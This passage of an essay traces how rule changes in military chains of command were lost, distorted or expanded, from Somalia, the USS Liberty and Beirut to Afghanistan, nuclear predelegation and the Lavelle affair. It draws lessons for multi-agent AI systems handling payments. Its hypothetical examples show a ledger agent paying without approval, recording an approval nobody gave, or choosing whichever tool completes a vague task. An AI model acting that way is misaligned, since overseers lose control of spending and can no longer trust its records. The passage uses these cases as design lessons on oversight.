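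- Anticipate attack, and use force first only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- Measure the force used, if there is time.
- Protect only human life with deadly force, plus any property the commander has designated.

Soldiers would practice these rules in realistic scenarios, and a sergeant would judge their decisions. Commanders would then change the rules by adjusting a letter. For an evacuation from a hostile country, a commander might amend the A to let soldiers fire first on anyone in a certain police uniform. Each division would also have three alert levels (green, amber and red), with arming, readiness and similar arrangements worked out beforehand. A change would then consist of a color and perhaps a line of text, added to what soldiers already knew.

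Martins answered several objections. One was that soldiers drilled in restraint would fight less well in a real war. Martins replied that disciplined fire helps in any war, because it saves ammunition for use against the enemy and reduces accidents among friendly troops. Another was that coalition diplomacy might demand limits that RAMP could not express. Martins replied that the annex to the operation order could still contain them. A further objection was that the scheme neglected operations shared with navies and air forces. Martins replied that a ship's captain is older and more experienced than an eighteen-year-old rifleman, and can cope better with a written code.

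The remaining objection is harder to dismiss: the scheme becomes as complicated as the old one once commanders start adding supplements. Martins replied that soldiers with a solid base of training could absorb the additions. But if people under stress return to what they have practiced most, they are most likely to forget last week's supplement. Forgetting an added restriction may get someone killed, which is worse than the hesitation caused by forgetting an added permission. So the standing rules should be cautious, and supplements should mostly add permissions. Martins could draw on memory research and many court-martial records, but RAMP itself had not been tried.

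The case for a small standing set of rules applies only partly to software. Unlike a rifleman, an agent can reread the current rules before every action. But it can still receive many instructions from different sources with no indication of which prevails, which was Martins's complaint about legislation. In the payment run, the standing rule might be that nobody pays without the manager's approval, and the monthly supplement would then contain only the ceiling and the list of vendors.

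### Amendments in Somalia

The American-led force that entered Somalia in December 1992 gave its ground troops a card. They could defend themselves against attacks or threats of attack, had to use minimum force, and could not seize other people's property to accomplish the mission. Some troops read it more narrowly than intended. In a sworn statement that Martins quotes, a Marine sergeant recalled being told not to fire at civilians "unless we're fired on first". The card did not require this restriction, which someone between headquarters and the sergeant had added by word of mouth.

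The force also changed how it treated armed Somalis. According to Psywarrior's *Enforcing Security Rules*, people in Mogadishu could at first carry weapons as long as they did not threaten the troops or point the weapons at them. After continuing trouble, the force banned all weapons from the streets. Troops announced such bans by leaflet. A leaflet for the town of Afgooye listed machine guns, mortars and vehicles with mounted weapons, and warned that soldiers would confiscate them on sight. Somalis had to be told of the change as well as the soldiers enforcing it, because a man who had not heard of the ban would look as if he were defying it.

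The card had no rule on protecting equipment. A further amendment, issued as a fragmentary order, authorized Army soldiers to use deadly force, if necessary, to stop people from stealing weapons and night-vision goggles. The words "if necessary" were the only limit. A soldier could take the order to mean that shooting was now the standard response to theft, or that it remained a last resort after shouting and grabbing had failed. Martins reports the worry that the order would confuse soldiers, and also an Army lawyer's account that scenario training made clear they had to try lesser means first.

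The original order stated what was new but did not make equally clear which of the old limits still applied. Martins proposed phrasing it as a supplement to the P in RAMP. The commander would add weapons and goggles to the designated property and leave the M unchanged, so the duty to measure force would plainly still apply.

The UN force that took over in 1993 used fragmentary orders for its rules too, including Fragmentary Order 39. Reilly's *The Rules of Engagement in the Conduct of Special Operations* reprints the force's rules of engagement in one appendix and Fragmentary Orders 39 and 101 in another. The number 39 shows that there were earlier orders, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, changed when soldiers could shoot.

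### What a message between agents often lacks

Suppose the lead agent passes on the finance manager's change of mind as "Keep the batch under $30,000 and leave out the printing firm." The sentence is accurate, but it lacks five things a good amendment should have.

- An issuer with authority. A ROEAUTH comes from a named headquarters with the power to decide. The ledger agent cannot tell from this sentence whether the manager set the new ceiling or the lead agent made it up.
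- A serial number. Without one, an agent that finds two ceilings in its instructions has to guess which is later, and an agent that missed a change has no gap to notice.
- An effective time. The Sanremo format has no paragraph for this either, although the same handbook's model warning to shipping takes effect "immediately". The manager would have to state whether the new ceiling covers a batch that the ledger agent has already drafted.
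- An explicit replacement. The message should cancel the $50,000 ceiling by name and repeat that the ban on paying before approval remains in force. Otherwise an agent might take the new instruction for the complete set.
- An acknowledgement. The Sanremo format does not ask for one, and armies get it through the backbrief. The ledger agent could do the same by restating the ceiling, the excluded vendor and the ban on paying before it resumes work.

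## Rule changes that arrived late, in part or altered

Even a perfectly worded amendment from a commander can be lost, delayed or altered as it passes down the chain of command. Official investigators have traced some of these failures to a specific hour, card or radio frequency. But they investigate after disasters, so their work can't be used to estimate how often changes get lost without anyone being hurt.

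### The order to move the USS Liberty

In early June 1967 the USS Liberty, an American ship that collected radio signals, was heading for a station off the Sinai peninsula. The Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington had set its schedule on 1 June, which let it come within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel. War broke out on 5 June, and the Navy's European headquarters in London told the Sixth Fleet's carrier force to stay at least 100 miles from the Egyptian coast. That restriction did not cover the Liberty, which came under the fleet's control two days later. Even then the ship worked for the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Agency. *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* (Cox, 2017) describes the resulting chain of command as convoluted.

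Late on 7 June, the Chief of Naval Operations questioned whether the ship should be so close to the fighting. The Joint Chiefs raised its minimum distances to 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel, and little more than an hour later to 100 miles from both. Neither change reached the ship in time. A clerk at the Army's communications center in the Pentagon saw a naval task force among the addressees of the first change and assumed the task force was in the Pacific, so the message went there.

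The table traces the second change. Its times are in Greenwich Mean Time and come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* and *Attack on a Sigint Collector, the U.S.S. Liberty* (Gerhard and Millington, 1981), a history written for the National Security Agency.

| Time | Progress of the 100-mile order |
|---|---|
| 23:50, 7 June | A major on the Joint Chiefs' staff phones naval headquarters in London |
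| 00:01, 8 June | London has a message to the fleet ready, but holds it for written confirmation |
| 03:25 | The confirmation reaches London |
| 04:40 | After trouble with the connection, the Sixth Fleet's duty officer acknowledges the order |
| 09:17 | The fleet's staff releases an order to the ship |
| 10:35 | The order goes out to a relay station in Morocco, after other urgent traffic |
| About 12:00 | Israeli aircraft attack the Liberty |
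| 12:38 | A second relay station, at Asmara, sends the order to Greece by mistake |
| 15:25 | Asmara finally broadcasts it to the ship |

The order took more than 15 hours to get from the phone call to the right broadcast. It spent almost eleven of those hours with headquarters staff or waiting for a free circuit, then less than five at relay stations.

The London headquarters held its message because the caller was only a major. It moved ships on a spoken order only if an admiral or general gave it, or if someone could cite the date and time stamp of a written order. A secure line or an authentication code would not have been enough. London asked European Command, the headquarters between it and Washington, to get the stamp. But the major had also called European Command and told a different duty officer, on another floor, that London had promised to act, so European Command did nothing.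 When London called again three hours later, each headquarters asked the other what it was doing.

The London rule was a sensible defense against false or unapproved orders, but it required as much proof to move a ship away from a war as to move one toward it. A mistaken withdrawal would have meant losing some intelligence, and the Joint Chiefs' staff had already asked how much and accepted the loss.

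The fleet's staff then took another four and a half hours. A draft was ready by 06:30, but the officers who had to release it were preparing for a press conference to rebut Egyptian claims that the fleet was helping Israel. The Liberty's patrol line was about 13 miles offshore. At its top speed of 18 knots, the ship would have needed about five hours to reach the new limit, so an order by 07:00 would probably have been early enough.

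A backup copy also failed. European Command sent its own confirmation, with the Liberty among the addressees, and it went out on the correct broadcast at 10:59, an hour before the attack. But the confirmation gave no distance. European Command instead told the Navy to act on an earlier message, cited only by reference, which had gone to the Pacific by mistake. Even if the Liberty's radio operators received the confirmation, they could not have known from it that the ship had to move. The Sanremo practice of writing out each rule in full guards against this failure.

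On 6 June the fleet's commander, Vice Admiral William Martin, sent the Liberty a warning to watch for attack and report any threat, and required an acknowledgement. The message included an instruction to listen to the Morocco broadcast. It was time-stamped 12 minutes before the ship switched to the Asmara broadcast, a change the ship had announced four days earlier. When no acknowledgement came, the fleet's staff began to trace the message. They had not finished when the attack came a day and a half later, and in the meantime they had also used Morocco to send the ship its order to move.

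Silence from this ship did not seem alarming because it had to suspend its collection work whenever it transmitted, and its crew had warned that position reports might be late. The Joint Chiefs of Staff team thought the warning had made every headquarters complacent about missing reports. Requiring an acknowledgement is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand what to do when it doesn't arrive.

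*Attack on the USS Liberty* (Stroh, 2009) reports that the attack killed 34 Americans and injured 171. The Joint Chiefs' team recommended that the reconnaissance staff in Washington stop bypassing the established chain, and that all the commands settle who may give spoken orders in a commander's name and how to authenticate those orders. It also wanted satellite terminals aboard ships and better methods of routing messages. Finally, it wanted the services to stop using the term "operational control" for arrangements like the Liberty's, in which the Sixth Fleet had this control on paper while the Joint Chiefs decided where the ship went.

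The team examined the orders and how they were transmitted, not why the ship was attacked. The foreword to Gerhard and Millington's history blames both an Israeli miscalculation and faulty American communications. Israel said its forces had attacked in error, but many survivors believe the attackers knew the ship was American. If the survivors are right, it is less certain that 100 miles of sea would have protected the Liberty, but the delays are documented in either case.

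### Two cards in Beirut

In Beirut in 1983, a rule change reached the Marines it was meant for within a week, but what everyone else inferred from it caused harm.

American Marines had been in Beirut since September 1982, most of them at the airport, as part of a multinational force supporting the Lebanese government. On 18 April 1983 a truck bomb destroyed the US embassy and killed more than 60 people. Some of the Marines then went to guard the buildings that the embassy's staff had moved into. On 1 May the Marine commander asked for rules for responding to attacks on those buildings by vehicle or on foot. On 7 May European Command allowed the guards to treat any attempt to breach a barrier or roadblock there as a hostile act.

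The Marine commander had the new rules printed on a Blue Card for the embassy guards. So that nobody would mix up the two sets of rules, all other Marines got a White Card with theirs. They had to keep a loaded magazine in the weapon but no round in the chamber, unless an officer ordered otherwise or they had to act in immediate self-defense. They also had to call on local forces to help with any self-defense, and the card had no rules about vehicles.

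A commission under Admiral Robert Long later found, in the Department of Defense's *Report of the DOD Commission on Beirut International Airport Terrorist Act* (1983), that the headquarters in the chain had read the May rules in two ways. European Command thought that the original rules of September 1982 already allowed Marines to stop a vehicle forcing its way into their positions, and that the embassy needed extra rules only because guarding it went beyond self-defense. The Marine commander concluded that the extra authority applied only at the embassy. This was a natural inference, because if a headquarters writes down that guards at one gate may use force against a truck, guards at the next gate will tend to assume that they may not.

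On 23 October a truck carrying explosives equivalent to more than 12,000 pounds of TNT broke through the perimeter at the airport and exploded inside the Marines' headquarters building, killing 241 Americans. Even after the attack, commanders read the rules in two different ways. That night the Marines' immediate superior, a naval commander, requested authority to fire on vehicles that approached at speed and ignored signals to stop. European Command replied that the existing rules already allowed this, while the naval headquarters in London approved the request as a change to the rules. A month later, the Sixth Fleet proposed that Marines be free to act against anyone trying to enter without authorization. European Command again answered that they already could, but this time agreed to write specific rules.

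The levels of command also disagreed about their mission to maintain a "presence". The Marine commanders thought it meant being visible without seeming threatening, and they weighed security measures against that aim. They also believed they had some duty to keep the airport open. Every headquarters in the chain understood that securing the airport was not part of the mission, yet four days after the bombing President Reagan said on television that guarding it was part of the Marines' task. The commission noted that the mission statement had gone down the chain with little added explanation, which hid these differences. Having subordinates explain back to their superiors what they thought "presence" required could have exposed the mismatch.

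Practice at the airport differed from the White Card too. For safety, the Marine commander had ordered the sentries at four posts not to load their weapons. Elsewhere, Marines found ways around the rules. In The American Legion's *They Came in Peace*, veterans recall that a unit under fire had to radio for permission before shooting back. One veteran, Renshaw, says his unit "started to make sure our radios didn't work", because the senior Marine present could then give permission.

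The commission concluded that the original rules, the mission statement and the two cards had together created a "mind-set" that left the Marines less ready for a truck bomb. It thought European Command should have explicitly extended the embassy rules to the whole force. It made no formal recommendation on these findings, but it did recommend that the Secretary of Defense consider disciplinary action over the chain of command's failure to supervise security.

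Better rules might not have made much difference. Based on the FBI's analysis, the commission believed that the bomb would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had exploded on the road 330 feet from the building. About 350 people were living there, and a sentry with a Blue Card could not have changed that. Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing* reports that a House subcommittee put more weight on slack security and poor intelligence, and accused the whole chain of command of "very serious errors in judgment". In a statement reproduced by Beirut Memorial, the head of the Marine Corps, General Paul X. Kelley, defended the rules as carefully constructed. The two cards are strong evidence that a partial rule change can mislead people it does not cover, but weaker evidence of why so many died.

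### Codes and radio frequencies over northern Iraq

From 1991, an international task force kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. US Air Force fighters patrolled the zone, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to Kurdish villages. The task force directed both, but they worked from different information. The fighter pilots' daily tasking order did not give the helicopters' flight times, and the helicopter crews did not know all the airspace procedures.

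On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters entered the zone to check it for hostile aircraft. Two Black Hawk helicopters were already there, though no other aircraft were supposed to be there yet. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown radar contacts to the AWACS, the radar plane controlling flights in the area. The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had entered the zone but did not tell the fighters. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency and heard none of this. Each fighter pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters, at a speed and distance that made seeing any markings unlikely. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The second pilot could not identify them but did not say so when asked. The fighters shot down both helicopters, killing all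 26 people aboard.

Military aircraft carry a device that answers an electronic query with a code, so that friendly forces can recognize them. Aircraft in this operation had to change one of their codes when they crossed from Turkey into the zone, but the Black Hawks still had the wrong one set. The head of the Air Force's accident board concluded that this was why the fighters' queries got no reply, but GAO rejected that conclusion. A later Air Force analysis could not explain the missing reply. Given the settings the fighter pilots said they used, some of their queries should have been answered whatever code the helicopters had set. The wrong code shows that the two services were following different rules, but it does not explain why the fighters fired.

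In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer, offered a wider explanation he called "practical drift", the slow separation of what people do from what the written procedure requires. It begins with sensible local adjustments. For example, the written rules called for helicopters entering Iraq to switch to the frequency the fighters used. Because the helicopters usually landed just across the border, AWACS controllers had become used to leaving them on the frequency for aircraft in transit. As long as helicopters and fighters rarely met, the shortcut caused no harm and nothing prompted anyone to correct it. When they did meet, each crew assumed the others were following the written rules, but none of them still followed those rules fully.

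By this account, no single person's mistake explains the shootdown, and disciplining individuals would not prevent another. A special Air Force task force instead attributed it to two performance failures, one by the AWACS crew and one by the fighter pilots. GAO's interviews support a third view. Officials of the operation told GAO investigators that F-15 pilots there had a discipline problem and that their rivalry with F-16 pilots had grown intense. About a week before the shootdown, the air commander's representative aboard the AWACS suspected a trap and told some F-15 pilots to stop pursuing an Iraqi aircraft. They ignored the instruction at first. The director of air operations then reminded fighter pilots orally that they must report to this officer whenever they met an unknown aircraft, but the two pilots involved in the shootdown did not do so on 14 April.

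Practical drift explains the codes and the frequencies well, because people had fallen into habits without noticing that they were breaking a rule. It is a weaker explanation for the failure to report, because the director had repeated that rule only days before. But the accident board never learned of the reminder, and one of its representatives told GAO that making such reports "may not have been common practice". A spoken reminder might not have reached every pilot, and it had to overcome a habit. GAO also found that the board had quoted a commander who wrongly said that the officer on the AWACS had no power to stop an engagement. The Department of Defense replied that these corrections would not have changed the board's overall conclusion, which blamed a chain of events that started with unclear guidance from the task force.

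Within a day of the shootdown, commanders had added the helicopters' flight times to the daily tasking order, modified the rules of engagement and defined the AWACS's duties more precisely. An Air Force team later made about 140 recommendations. Adding the flight times was probably the most valuable of the quick changes, because it put both services' flights on one list.

### Added restrictions in Afghanistan

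In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive to reduce civilian deaths. He reasoned that a force could win a firefight but lose the population's support. He told leaders at all levels to scrutinize and limit the use of force, such as air strikes, against houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. The directive did not take away the right of self-defense.

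The directive passed through regional commands, brigades and battalions before it reached a platoon. The evidence of what happened to it on the way is thinner than for the other cases, because it comes from reporters, Senate testimony and the investigation of one battle. The clearest example is in *The Runaway General* (2010), Michael Hastings's magazine profile of McChrystal. Soldiers near Kandahar showed Hastings a laminated card with instructions to patrol only where they were reasonably certain that they would not have to defend themselves with lethal force. McChrystal had not ordered this, and a unit that followed the card literally could not have patrolled any contested area. Hastings wrote that the rules had been distorted as they passed through the chain of command.

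The directive could have tightened on its way down even if every officer understood it. A colonel who has to keep a battalion within a limit may set a slightly tighter one, so that a junior officer's misjudgment still falls inside the original. The captain below may do the same. If each of four levels trims a tenth from what the level above allowed, the soldiers at the bottom have about two-thirds of the original authority. Officers also have an incentive to be strict, because they are more likely to face an investigation for approving a strike that kills civilians than for leaving a permission unused.

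At a Senate hearing in June 2010, General David Petraeus, the President's choice to succeed McChrystal, acknowledged that troops were worried about how commanders were applying the directive. That August he issued a revised version that kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinate commanders from restricting the guidance further without his approval. The American duty to report tightened rules up the chain did not clearly apply, because the directive was guidance on how to use force within the rules of engagement.

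Critics of the restrictions most often cite the battle of Ganjgal, on 8 September 2009. Insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers in a valley near the Pakistani border. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with them, wrote that commanders citing the new rules rejected repeated calls for artillery, despite being told that the targets were not near the village. Five Americans died, one of them a month later, along with several Afghan soldiers. Captain William Swenson, who fought there, complained to investigators about being second-guessed from a distant command post.

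The military's investigation mainly blamed poor leadership in the battalion's command post. Both explanations may be partly right, since officers who do not know what is happening on the ground are likely to choose the most cautious reading of a rule. But that makes it hard to judge from Ganjgal how much harm the directive did, let alone the added restrictions, because nobody can tell from one battle which refusals McChrystal's text required, which came from those restrictions, and which came from confusion.

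The evidence for restraint itself is better. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from air strikes fell more steeply, from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, although the war was growing. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) estimated in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* that a typical incident in which NATO forces harmed civilians led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. If that is correct, holding fire also protects soldiers, though often not the ones who requested artillery.

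These figures support the directive but do not show that a battalion was right to tighten it. A battalion may still have had good reason to, since its officers knew which valleys were crowded and which of their platoons were inexperienced. Petraeus's revision allowed for such cases by requiring approval for restrictions instead of forbidding them. Its main benefit was that the top commander would learn how the rules had changed further down the chain of command. However, seeking approval would cause delays, and some officers would probably drop a worthwhile precaution rather than ask a four-star general to approve it.

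### Which check would catch which failure

The Liberty would have benefited most from a prompt acknowledgement, with someone assigned to chase a missing one. Acknowledgements would not have helped in Beirut, because every Marine there had to carry a card and know what was on it, so a commander who asked for acknowledgements would have received them all. It would have been useful to ask both the Marine commander and European Command whether a sentry could shoot if a truck broke through the wire at the airport. They would have given different answers in May, when there was still time to reconcile them.

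In northern Iraq, acknowledgements could have been misleading. Everyone on the distribution list for the daily order might have confirmed it, and the confirmations would have looked complete, because no reply was expected from anyone left off the list. To find omissions, someone had to compare the list with everyone flying in the zone. In Afghanistan, the recipients were known, and each level could truthfully have reported that it was complying. To find the added restrictions, a headquarters had to collect the cards soldiers were carrying and compare them with the directive.

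The finance manager in the payment run would need the same checks after lowering the ceiling to $30,000. A reply from the ledger agent would confirm that the new figure had arrived. A test question, such as whether the agent may still pay a batch it drafted earlier, would reveal whether it had misread the scope of the change. The manager would also need a list of every agent able to draw on the account, including any that joined after the task began, and a copy of the instruction as the last agent received it. Comparing that copy with the original would show whether an intermediate agent had dropped the ban on paying or cut the ceiling to $25,000 to be safe.

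All of these checks except the test question depend on records, and drift leaves few. No order mentioned the helicopter crews' habit of staying on the transit frequency, so comparing documents would not have revealed it. Finding it required someone to listen to the radio on an ordinary day.

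## How a delegate comes to hold more authority than it was given

The officers who tightened General McChrystal's directive in Afghanistan passed on less authority than they had received. Authority can also grow as it is passed down, and the delegate who ends up with too much often believes that somebody approved it. This can happen when a commander passes on a power that the principal meant only the commander to hold, when a superior privately encourages what the written rules forbid, when an order contains one imprecise word, or when a program keeps access it no longer needs.

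### Passing on an emergency power

In the 1950s American officials feared that a Soviet attack on Washington would kill the President before anyone could order a response. President Eisenhower therefore authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, which is known as *predelegation*. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces predelegation from Eisenhower's request for a policy in March 1956 to the instructions he approved in late 1959. The instructions went to the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands.

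The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces part of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, which set tight conditions on the grant. A commander could act only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the President or a successor, and the authority lapsed as soon as communication was possible again. Each commander also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the attack had to endanger American territory or major American forces, which excluded minor clashes, but a conventional attack could qualify.

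Eisenhower also limited how far down the authority could go. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 White House analysis, quotes the original limit, which allowed the authority to reach the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but nobody below them. By December of that year, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower was concerned that the authority should not pass to a lower commander, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. This was stricter than the earlier wording, which could have included the Seventh Army's commander because it was a numbered army.

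Eisenhower paid close attention to how commanders might interpret the instructions. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would decide to destroy targets on land if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He later asked the deputy defense secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the instructions, much as a backbrief would. He expected only six or seven commanders to read them, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them.

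Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, saw the lower end of this chain. Around 1960, as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, he worked for Admiral Harry Felt, the American commander in the Pacific. In an interview reproduced in Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine* (2023), he said that Felt had delegated the authority to the Seventh Fleet and down to various commanders, who had delegated it further.

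Ellsberg's best-known example is Kunsan, an air base in South Korea. Papers Past's *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*, a 1977 newspaper report, gives his account of a major there who had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. Ellsberg told Davies (2017), in *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War*, that the base commander believed he could send the planes off if he thought they were in danger. The pilots were supposed to circle at a rendezvous point and return unless they received an order to attack. When Ellsberg asked what they would really do, the commander said he thought most of them would come back, but added that if one went ahead, "they might as well all go".

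Ellsberg said in 1977 that Eisenhower had delegated this authority, two decades before the government released the documents that proved it. That is a good reason to take the rest of his account seriously, but the evidence for what happened at the lower levels is mainly his memory of conversations. Felt's first step may have been within the rules, because the Seventh Fleet was a numbered fleet. The major at Kunsan was far below any level Eisenhower had allowed, but nobody may ever have passed the authority to Kunsan. With 12 planes on an exposed base, the major could have decided on his own that he ought to get them off the ground.

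Keeping the instructions secret prevented leaks, but it probably made such mistakes easier, because an officer who had heard of an emergency power could not look up its conditions. The central condition also changed meaning as it was passed down. Felt could use the power when he could not reach the President, but an officer at Kunsan would know only that headquarters was not answering. Ellsberg says that communications in the Pacific failed for part of every day. If each of three links fails independently 5% of the time, the person at the bottom is cut off from the top about 14% of the time. A condition written for a national catastrophe could therefore be met at a remote base on an ordinary day.

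Later presidents heard warnings about this and kept the arrangement. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy told John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy still let the instructions stand, and in 1964 McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version. The case for some delegation was strong, as even Ellsberg accepted, because without it one bomb on Washington could have prevented any retaliation.

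Something similar could happen in the payment run. Suppose the finance manager lets the lead agent approve urgent bills under $500 if it cannot reach the manager by Friday. The lead agent passes this on as "approve small urgent bills if you get no answer." The ledger agent then pays a bill because the checking agent is busy and has not replied. To prevent this, the manager would have to specify who may use the power, whether they may pass it on, and whose failure to reply triggers it. By default, Codex does not let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, which keeps the chain short, but a condition can change its meaning in a single handoff.

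### Encouragement off the record

General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the US Air Force's part of the war in Vietnam, in July 1971. The United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 but still sent reconnaissance planes there with armed escorts. The escorts could carry out "protective reaction" strikes. In the southern part of North Vietnam, they could hit a missile or anti-aircraft site that fired at an American aircraft or was "activated against" one, according to the rule quoted in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026). In practice, "activated against" meant that the site's radar had locked on and set off a warning tone in the pilot's headset.

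In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked their radars together, so that long-range search radars could track a plane for the missile crews. The crews switched on their own radar only at the last moment, and the warning tone came too late to help the pilot. American commanders believed this tactic brought down two planes in December. Lavelle concluded that every plane over the North was now "activated against" all the time.

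Commanders in the field asked for wider rules. Washington refused to change the text but encouraged them to make fuller use of the existing rules. By Lavelle's account, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told him privately in Saigon to interpret the rules liberally instead of asking Washington for a ruling, and promised to back him up. At a conference in Honolulu that December, Lieutenant General John Vogt relayed a similar message from Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that commanders should be more aggressive and the Joint Chiefs would not question their aiming points. Laird wrote in 2007 that he had authorized Lavelle to apply the rules "liberally", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general’s exoneration gains new urgency* (2010).

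A month later the Joint Chiefs gave a different answer in writing. On 5 January 1972 Lavelle bombed a radar site at Moc Chau that guided enemy fighters, after discussing it with his superior, General Creighton Abrams. The Joint Chiefs replied that they saw the logic but were "constrained by the specific operating authorities as written", and they told Abrams not to do it again.

On 23 January Lavelle ordered a strike on the airfield at Dong Hoi. The crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted, and Lavelle said in the command post that they could not report "no reaction". He later explained that he had wanted them to report hostile radar. But his director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, told the wing to report enemy fire. The standard form had options for missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters but not for radar, so the intelligence staff chose guns. On later missions,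 crews had orders to report a reaction whether or not there had been one. Headquarters had relied on a debatable reading of a rule, but the instructions that reached the sergeants who filled in the forms led them to make false records.

One of those sergeants, Lonnie Franks, wrote to a senator. The Air Force's inspector general then counted 28 unauthorized missions, and its chief of staff removed Lavelle from command. In October 1972 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him with two stars instead of the four he had held.

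White House tapes released decades later showed that President Nixon had wanted such strikes. On 3 February 1972 he told Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador to South Vietnam, that Abrams could hit missile sites without waiting for them to fire, and should call it protective reaction. "Do it, but don't say it," Nixon said. That June he told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority, but in private he complained that Laird knew well what protective reaction meant: "He winks, he says, 'Oh I understand.'"

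The tape is not the unequivocal authorization for the February and March strikes that Air & Space Forces Magazine treats it as. The magazine notes that the public record contains no direct evidence that Bunker passed the order on, and Lavelle could not have relied on an order he never received. The order also came too late for the Dong Hoi strike. Clodfelter has a better argument for the later strikes, about 70% of those disputed: Lavelle sent his superiors accurate daily summaries of them, which reached Nixon, and nobody objected. When someone reads an accurate report and doesn't object, that is some evidence of consent, though it does not change a written rule. Lavelle also seems to have believed that the rule set limits. He refused to attack 60 tanks near the border because his authority covered only air defenses.

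Official bodies have disagreed about the case ever since. An Air Force records board found that Lavelle had sufficient authorization, and in 2010 President Obama posthumously nominated him for promotion back to four stars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle Nomination Hits Snag* reports that the Senate committee's leaders thought the Pentagon's analysis incomplete, and the committee rejected the request. A later review led by William Webster, a former head of the FBI, found that Lavelle's conduct was honorable before he took the Vietnam command but declined to say the same of his time there. Congress followed that review and gave him three stars in the defense act for 2025. Clodfelter, who argues Lavelle's side, objects that the review never examined essential documents that remained secret until late 2015.

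Much of the dispute comes from how Laird used his office as Secretary of Defense. He encouraged a new reading of the existing rule instead of pressing for a new one in writing. This let the strikes go ahead but left Lavelle to answer for them. A finance manager could do the same by telling the lead agent to "be pragmatic about the approval step this month." If the payment form then offers only "approved" and "rejected", the ledger agent may record an approval that nobody gave. A third choice, such as "approval implied but not confirmed", would at least let anyone reading the record see the doubt.

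### A word that each listener fills in

Canada sent its Airborne Regiment to Somalia in December 1992 as part of the American-led force. The regiment camped at Belet Huen, where intruders often got through the wire to steal. In late January its commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Carol Mathieu, told his officers that soldiers could shoot at thieves in some circumstances, which stretched the rules of engagement. On 4 March a patrol shot two Somali men who were running away, killing one.

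On 16 March Major Anthony Seward, who commanded one of the regiment's companies, told his officers that they could "abuse" captured intruders. Captain Michael Sox passed the instruction on to his platoon. That night soldiers caught Shidane Arone, a 16-year-old Somali, hiding in an abandoned compound next to the base. A sergeant guarding Arone reportedly left him with Master Corporal Clayton Matchee after saying he didn't care what the soldiers did as long as they didn't kill him. Matchee and Private Kyle Brown tortured Arone and beat him to death.

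Seward said he had meant the physical force needed to capture intruders. But the word "abuse" left unclear how much force was allowed and whether it had to stop once the prisoner was tied up. Seward's officers may have guessed his meaning from the discussion, but Sox's soldiers received the word without the discussion. By the time the sergeant left the bunker, the only limit anyone had stated was that Arone should live. Nobody in this chain could have authorized what followed, because the law forbids torturing prisoners, even on a superior's orders.

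*Dishonoured Legacy*, the 1997 report of a Commission of Inquiry under the judge Gilles Létourneau, blamed failures of leadership throughout the chain of command and found that the soldiers had too little training in the rules of engagement and in how to treat detainees. The government had cut the inquiry short before the commissioners could fully examine Arone's death, so much of the evidence about Seward's instruction comes from courts martial. The courts martial convicted Brown of manslaughter and torture, and Seward of negligent performance of duty.

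The word alone does not explain the killing. Seward's company had discipline problems before it left Canada, and other soldiers heard Arone's screams and did not stop the beating. But an order to hold intruders unharmed and hand them to the local police would have given any of those soldiers a clear rule to cite.

Messages between agents often contain vague verbs. If a lead agent tells a ledger agent to "sort out the printing firm's account", the instruction could mean asking about the disputed invoices, paying them or deleting the firm from the vendor list. A ledger agent that has tools for all three must choose, and it may favor whichever one completes the task. The lead agent can avoid this by naming the operation ("list the disputed invoices and change nothing"), so that the ledger agent can compare the instruction with its tools.

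### Access left over from another job

An agent can also exceed its authority without receiving a misleading message. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which involved Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

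The compiler also let customers name a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging output over the bills.

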